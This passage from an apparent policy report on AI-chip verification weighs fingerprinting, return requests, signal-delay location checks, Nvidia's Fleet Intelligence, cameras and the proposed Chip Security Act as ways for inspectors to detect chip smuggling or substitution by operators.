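### From 24 chips to 100,000

The experiment's 24 chips form 276 pairs. If the pairs are treated as independent, finding no false matches among them is consistent with a false-match rate of up to about 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the experiment is too small to show it. In a stock of 100,000 chips, a 1 per cent rate would give each chip about 1,000 lookalikes. Even a rate of one in a million would produce about 5,000 pairs of lookalikes among the stock's roughly five billion pairs.

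How much this matters depends on what the inspector is trying to establish. To check whether a chip is the one selected, the inspector compares it with a single record. If the operator substituted a randomly chosen innocent chip, a test with a 1 per cent false-match rate would catch the substitution 99 per cent of the time, which is more than the worked example requires.

But the operator could search its 95,000 innocent chips for one whose fingerprint resembles that of an implicated chip. At a 1 per cent false-match rate, it would find about 950 candidates. Its best defence against the inspector's secret seeds would be a chip that resembles the implicated one on every seed. If resemblance on one seed is independent of resemblance on the next, three new seeds would reduce a candidate's chance of passing to one in a million. But if physically similar chips match on all seeds, extra seeds would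 hardly help. Tee and Happel's test with 16 seeds doesn't settle which is true, but comparing a few thousand chips on many seeds would.

False matches are a bigger problem for an inspector trying to catch an operator showing the same chips at two sites. In the worked example, the inspector compares 175 chips at one site with 175 at the other, which takes 30,625 comparisons. A 1 per cent false-match rate would produce about 306 false matches even if the operator was honest. The rate would have to be well below one in 30,625 for a match to be reliable evidence that a chip had been shown twice.

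The opposite error is failing to recognise a genuine chip. If single readings are wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, an inspector who checks 60 genuine chips has a 52 per cent chance of misidentifying at least one. Repeating the reading takes only three seconds and should fix errors caused by random noise, but it won't fix those caused by a lasting change in the chip.

Tee and Happel name several possible causes of such changes that they have not tested, including transport, switching the power off and on, temperature changes and ageing. A chip may train models at high temperature for years between registration and inspection. Transport matters if operators send selected chips to a neutral site. Some of the difference between chips may also come from their servers, so a chip might give a different fingerprint on the inspector's test server. Researchers could test for these effects by moving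 the same chips between servers several times over a year and fingerprinting them after each move.

Inspectors could update a chip's record as it ages, but they would have to be sure that it was still the same chip, for example by checking its device key during the same visit. Tee and Happel also suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions, or modelling how the fingerprints change.

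The remaining danger is that an operator could model a chip well enough to calculate its answer to a new seed without having the chip. Nobody has shown how hard this would be, and Tee and Happel think finding out will take several rounds of attack and redesign. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who had learned to simulate one could still be caught by another. Simulation is also harder when the inspector is standing beside a disconnected server, because the operator can't send the seed to a larger computer.

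*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that chip registries are achievable in the near term, but cites a warning that identifying chips by their physical differences needs more research on security and feasibility. For now, inspectors could use a fingerprint as a second test alongside the device key. An operator that had copied a key would then also have to imitate the chip's physical behaviour. A failed fingerprint test alone should lead to further checks, not an accusation.

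### A steady fingerprint on two different products

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) gives some evidence that fingerprints can remain stable under load. It describes a program meant to let cloud customers check a rented GPU without special access or a key from the manufacturer. The program measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different regions of memory. These delays depend on the chip's layout, and the resulting map serves as the fingerprint.

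An RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, ran at full load for six hours and was fingerprinted about once a minute. The delays for each processing unit typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, and all 358 fingerprints had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. The fingerprint therefore stayed stable during six hours of heavy use at a steady 62°C, but the test doesn't show whether it would remain stable over several years in a data centre.

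Alpay and Alpay then compared the card with a different product, the RTX PRO 6000, and told the two apart with 100 per cent accuracy, even after removing differences in average speed. Their maps should differ by design, because one has 170 processing units and the other 188, and they have different amounts of cache memory. An operator replacing an implicated H100 would use another H100. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their comparison does not show that the method can separate two chips of the same model, and rely on earlier research for that.

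The method may be more useful for catching cheap substitutes, because the program could recognise the different memory layouts of different chip generations. A B200, for instance, contains two pieces of silicon in one package, and crossing from one to the other takes an extra 30 cycles. The older V100 shows no such division. Like a speed test, this could expose an old chip relabelled as a new one. Alpay and Alpay warn that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the program, so inspectors would need to treat a refusal as a violation.

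### What a confirmed identity leaves open

An electronic identity check works only if the chip is present and switched on. A broken chip cannot sign a challenge or run the signal race used to fingerprint it, so inspectors can check only its label.

Even if a chip is present, genuine and idle during an inspection, the operator could have used it in a prohibited run until the previous evening. Attestation shows only which firmware the chip is running now, and a fingerprint shows only how its circuits behave now. Inspectors need the log to check the chip's past use, and they need the identity check to know which chip the log belongs to.

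Even a perfect device key cannot reveal an unregistered chip unless somebody brings the chip to an inspector or connects it to a service that checks its key.

The registry may be wrong. A genuine chip's entry can list the wrong owner or location, or pair its key with the wrong serial number. Suppose inspectors first record identities when the operator already has its 100,000 chips. The operator could hide the 5,000 implicated chips and present 5,000 uninvolved ones, bought elsewhere, under the hidden chips' serial numbers. Inspectors would record the substitutes' fingerprints as authentic. The substitutes would match the registry at every later inspection, and if the original chips ever turned up, their fingerprints would be the ones that failed to match.

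Enrolment, which means recording a chip's identity for later comparison, has to happen before anyone has reason to distrust the chip's owner. The best place is the factory or packaging plant, with inspectors from both sides present. They would record the serial number, the certificate for the device key and a set of fingerprints, then link these to a board and a server when the manufacturer assembles them. Fingerprinting a chip eight times on each of 100 seeds would take about 39 minutes at Tee and Happel's speed. At four seeds per check, 100 seeds would be enough for 25 checks.

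For chips already in use, device keys have an advantage over fingerprints because Nvidia created the keys at the factory. If Nvidia kept a record of which key went with which serial number, inspectors could use it to expose the 5,000 substitutes described above, whereas no such record exists for fingerprints. Some older chips also lack device keys. Shavit noted in 2023 that many of the accelerators already sold lacked the necessary security features. Inspectors could still fingerprint those chips now and detect any later swap, but they would have to rely on the operator's word, backed by sales records, for which chips they were fingerprinting.

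## Short-notice return requests and remote location checks

A device key can confirm a chip's identity, but inspectors also need to receive the chip before the operator has time to evade the inspection. Unannounced visits keep that time short but are expensive. Several recent proposals try to keep it short without sending a team.

### Recalling a chip at 24 to 48 hours' notice

Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests for American chips sold abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours.

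Suppose that at nine on a Tuesday morning the bureau asks for a chip in a Singapore data centre. A technician looks up which server holds the chip, waits for the customer's job to move to another machine, removes the chip and fits a replacement. A carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS collects the chip that afternoon and delivers it early on Wednesday. Embassy staff compare its serial number with the export records, check that it isn't a replica or a different chip with a copied number, and send it back. If the chip arrives late, never arrives or shows signs of tampering, the bureau investigates or sends an inspector.

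The registry doesn't exist yet. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to include chips that foreign companies have resold, but they doubt that every government would cooperate. If the registry didn't record those resales, some requests would go to companies that no longer own the chips.

### Could somebody fly the chip back in time?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the tight deadline helps confirm that the chip was already in the country when the request went out. That depends on how fast someone could bring it in from abroad. A direct flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes about five and a half hours. It might take two hours to remove the chip from a server in Shanghai, five to get it to the airport and onto a flight, and two and a half to clear customs and drive into the city, which brings the total to 15 hours. The ground times are guesses, but doubling them would only bring the total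 to about 25 hours, so meeting a 48-hour deadline cannot show that the chip was in Singapore when the request went out.

A 24-hour deadline would probably defeat a smuggler who relied on ordinary air freight, because paperwork at both ends slows it down. But an accelerator fits in hand luggage, so a passenger could bring it back faster. Requiring the chip to be returned through an established carrier helps a little, since it would have to reach Singapore and then wait for collection.

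The operator would not have to make many of these trips. If 5,000 of its 100,000 chips were in China and the bureau asked for 60 a year, about three of those 60 would be in China. Even if customs officers caught one traveller in ten, the operator would have a 73 per cent chance of getting all three through. A request for 60 chips from one site on the same day would be much harder to meet. If half the site's chips had gone to China, about 30 would have to come back at once.

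A better rule would put the deadline on collection instead of delivery. The bureau could send the carrier to the chip's registered address and give the operator four hours to hand it over in a sealed box. The flight from Shanghai alone takes longer than that. A chip could still arrive by road from Malaysia, but the main purpose of the US rules is to keep chips out of China.

A chip involved in violating an AI agreement may have been at its registered site all along. The danger in that case is that the operator will substitute another chip, because a return request gives the operator the serial number up to two days before anyone examines the chip. Inspectors who rely on return requests therefore need a much better test of the chip's identity than inspectors who name the chip when they arrive.

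### The burden on operators and embassies

The operator in the worked example already replaces about 450 broken chips a year, so 60 return requests would add 13 per cent to that work. The bureau could lend a reserve chip to keep the rest of the server running while the selected one was away. Returning chips from newer hardware would be harder. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, accelerators share boards with other processors, so the operator would have to disconnect the liquid cooling and send a whole board.

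The embassies would need secure storage, a standard intake procedure and staff who could recognise a fake chip. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. If 50 operators in those countries each received 60 requests a year, the three embassies would handle 3,000 chips in total, or about four per embassy each working day. At Megaspeed's average import price, each chip would be worth about $34,000.

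Embassy staff could handle four parcels a day if they only had to read labels. Testing device keys is more work, because an H100 from an eight-chip server will not run in an ordinary computer. Each embassy would need a matching server and someone who could install the chip without damaging it.

An agreement between the United States and China could not use embassies this way. An American operator could hardly send a Blackwell chip to a Chinese consulate while US rules bar their export to China. The chip would have to go to a neutral site, perhaps several days away, which is another reason to apply the deadline to collection.

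### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

A running chip can give evidence of its location without leaving the rack. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs a reply with its device key. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives t seconds after the challenge left, and both travelled by fibre, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

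200,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back, so each millisecond of delay corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometres. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 7 milliseconds from a chip in a data centre 30 kilometres away. The signal spent only 0.3 milliseconds travelling, and computers and network equipment took up the rest. The inspector can't separate the two, so the reply shows only that the chip is within 700 kilometres. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, which would extend the limit to 1,050 kilometres. Both limits rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

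A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Reply times also vary for chips that haven't been moved, so the inspector has to set a time limit that nearly all of them can meet. If they take between 2 and 7 milliseconds, the limit has to be about 7. A more distant chip could then pass if the extra round trip took less than 5 milliseconds, which is equivalent to 500 kilometres of fibre each way. That margin is far too small to hide a move from Singapore to China, but more than enough to hide one from Hanoi, which is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border.

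Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the variation by building a 5G radio into the chip's package and giving each approved site its own mobile-phone cell, so that replies bypass the operator's computers. In their simulations, the system rejected every reply that came over a 300-kilometre relay, whereas ordinary 5G could do this only at 2,000 kilometres. Existing chips lack the radio, and the simulations covered one device on an otherwise idle cell, though a real cell might serve thousands of chips.

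In one design, the chip needs a short-lived permit to keep computing and receives a new one each time it passes a location check. That would stop a smuggled chip from working, which no inspection can do. It would also give a foreign verifier the power to shut down a data centre, and many governments would refuse to buy such chips.

### What a reply leaves unproved

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but an operator in the worked example could move racks to another of its sites across town and pass the check both before and after the move. The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is computing.

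The check also relies on the device key staying in the chip. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Operators can also manipulate the delays, and Avellar and Grunewald note that an adversary who controlled a landmark could falsify the measurements. They suggest countering these attacks with dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a specific location.

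These weaknesses matter less for export controls, where it is already useful to learn cheaply which country a chip is in. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. A rudimentary version already works on H100s.

Chips in boxes can't reply to a remote location check, so the check would have revealed nothing about the tens of thousands of Blackwells that Megaspeed may have kept in warehouses. A chip that disappears between the port and the data centre never sends a first reply. A smuggled chip would also stop replying, but so would legitimate spares and broken chips.

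Inspectors can still use a chip's failure to reply when deciding which chips to recall. Suppose 10,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips don't reply, and 5,000 of those are in China while the rest are ordinary spares. Half the silent chips are missing, so five return requests drawn from that group would be about as likely to catch a missing chip as 60 drawn from the whole registry. For chips that are running, the landmark could send a challenge at the same moment as the return request. An answer within a few milliseconds would show that the chip was nearby at that moment, which a 48-hour delivery deadline can't do.

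### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced location-checking software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it lets customers monitor their chips' health and verify their integrity, and it uses server data and signal delays to assess where the chips are. Customers could choose whether to install it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the reporting program runs under the operator's control, so the operator can disable it.

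On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person and that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips. One hundred thousand is about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips Epoch AI counts worldwide. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval, but worried that the new US rules could slow business with honest buyers.

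The requirement makes switching off the software suspicious. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when it takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report saying that cloud providers in the region must join to qualify for official partner status. Losing that status would hurt a company that wanted to keep buying from Nvidia, but not one that already had all the chips it planned to smuggle.

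Voltgrid News also reports that the tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. If so, the tool can't run its strongest check on H100s, even though they can sign attestation reports. The diverted chips that The Information described were Blackwells, and they would have stopped sending reports when the smugglers dismantled the servers. Nvidia could have noticed within a day if the software had been on the servers and someone had followed up on the missing reports.

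An inspector under an AI agreement would need to receive the signed replies directly and run some of the landmark servers, rather than rely on Nvidia's results alone. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in finding that its customers are honest.

### Watching the building continuously

Permanent cameras at every exit would make advance notice of inspections much less useful to the operator. Scher and Thiergart's main reason for installing cameras is to ensure that declared chips stay in the data centre.

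The cameras have to work almost all the time. In the worked example, staff could remove 500 implicated chips from a site in about 95 minutes, so a two-hour camera failure at the loading dock would give them enough time. Inspectors could respond to any failure of more than an hour with a same-day visit and a random draw from the site's serial numbers. They would also have to match each departing server to a declared repair or sale, which would be easy at the usual rate of a few a week but tedious while the operator was replacing a whole generation of hardware.

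Inspectors who watch from a distance also have to decide whether to believe the picture. Avellar and Grunewald warn that real-time deepfake software could replace a camera's feed with synthetic video of a compliant data centre. They recommend several safeguards:

- Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, and sends encrypted video over a channel the auditor controls.
- Each camera is in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampers with it appears on film.
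- Laser scanners monitor the space around the equipment, as in a system for nuclear sites, so that a forger has to fool a second kind of sensor.
- The auditor asks staff to do unexpected things during a live session, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

Suitable equipment is hard to buy. The IAEA's own cameras are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial model with suitable security hardware, but could not confirm whether it records the time and place in its video.

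Certificates and encryption protect against a faked video feed, but they don't prevent staff from pointing a real camera at fake equipment. If the men in the Super Micro case had filmed their dummy servers with a certified camera, the video would have been authentic. Unpredictable instructions are more useful, particularly if the auditor asks staff to open a server, although the auditor can still see only that the chip inside has the right label.

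A stronger test would link the video to the device key. The auditor could choose a server on screen and ask a technician to unplug its network cable while its chips were answering signed challenges. The replies should stop at once and resume when the cable goes back in. A forger would have to synchronise the video with real chips that held the right keys. Using nearby landmarks at the same time would make it harder to pass the test with chips in another country.

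Avellar and Grunewald also describe a walkthrough in which employees carry a camera around the building as the auditor directs. This suits sites where nobody can install fixed cameras, but it happens on a scheduled day and gives no evidence about the days before. They rate both video methods as moderately effective, below on-site inspections, return requests and delay-based checks. That seems right for a single video call, but inspectors trying to detect relocation would learn more from a reliable camera at the loading dock than from a return request with a 48-hour deadline.

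### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress may soon make some of these measures compulsory for exported chips. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification within 180 days, according to the text on congress.wiki. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" on-site audits instead of location verification. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, still describes it as requiring location-verification technology.

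The choice matters because the mechanisms detect different things. The table compares them with the other measures above.

| Measure | Notice the operator gets | What a pass proves | Evasion left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return request, delivery deadline | 24–48 hours | The operator could produce the chip | Flying the chip back; substitution if the identity test is weak |
| Return request, collection deadline | About 4 hours | The chip was within a few hours of its registered site | Moves between nearby sites; substitution |
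| Signal-delay check | Almost none | Something with the chip's key is within a certain distance | Short moves; copied keys; manipulated delays |
| Fleet Intelligence | None once installed | The chip is reporting from roughly the right place | Disabling the software; chips in storage |
| Fixed cameras at exits | Continuous monitoring | No visible removal through a watched exit | Camera failures; false video; chips in bags |
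| Directed video walkthrough | Scheduled, but racks chosen live | Equipment with the right labels is on camera | Good replicas; false video; moves before or after |
| "Periodic" on-site audit | Not specified | The chips examined were there that day | Moves before or after, if the date is predictable |

Rehman wants random or very short-notice inspections alongside scheduled ones. The word "periodic" would allow Commerce to require at least two audits a year on secret dates, but also to accept one prearranged audit a year.

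Rehman also criticises the timetable. Commerce would have a year instead of 180 days to impose the first mechanisms. It would then have two years to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them, so the stronger mechanisms might not be in place until four years after the bill became law. A separate rule, due within a year, would make companies report any evidence of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm. That rule could be very useful because companies would have to tell the government when a chip stopped responding to location checks.

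The committee's text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks these records should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use them. They would also provide much of the registry that return requests need. Making them optional looks like a bigger weakness than the word "periodic", because even a surprise audit is of limited use if the inspector doesn't know which chips should be there.

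The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes Foster's account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

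Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports his account. A company that plans to require location software from foreign cloud providers can't easily claim that it is infeasible. The association has a better case if "feasible" means secure against a determined government, or if it speaks for chipmakers that have no comparable tool. Commerce could address the second concern by accepting audits from those companies at first.

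The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's draft would include it. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding to the House's draft a chip-security text that opens with an assessment of possible mechanisms, so the final wording may differ from the committee's.

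On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that leaders expected to release the full text within days. Both chambers still have to vote on it. If the final text keeps the committee's wording, the Commerce Department will decide whether the audits are unannounced.
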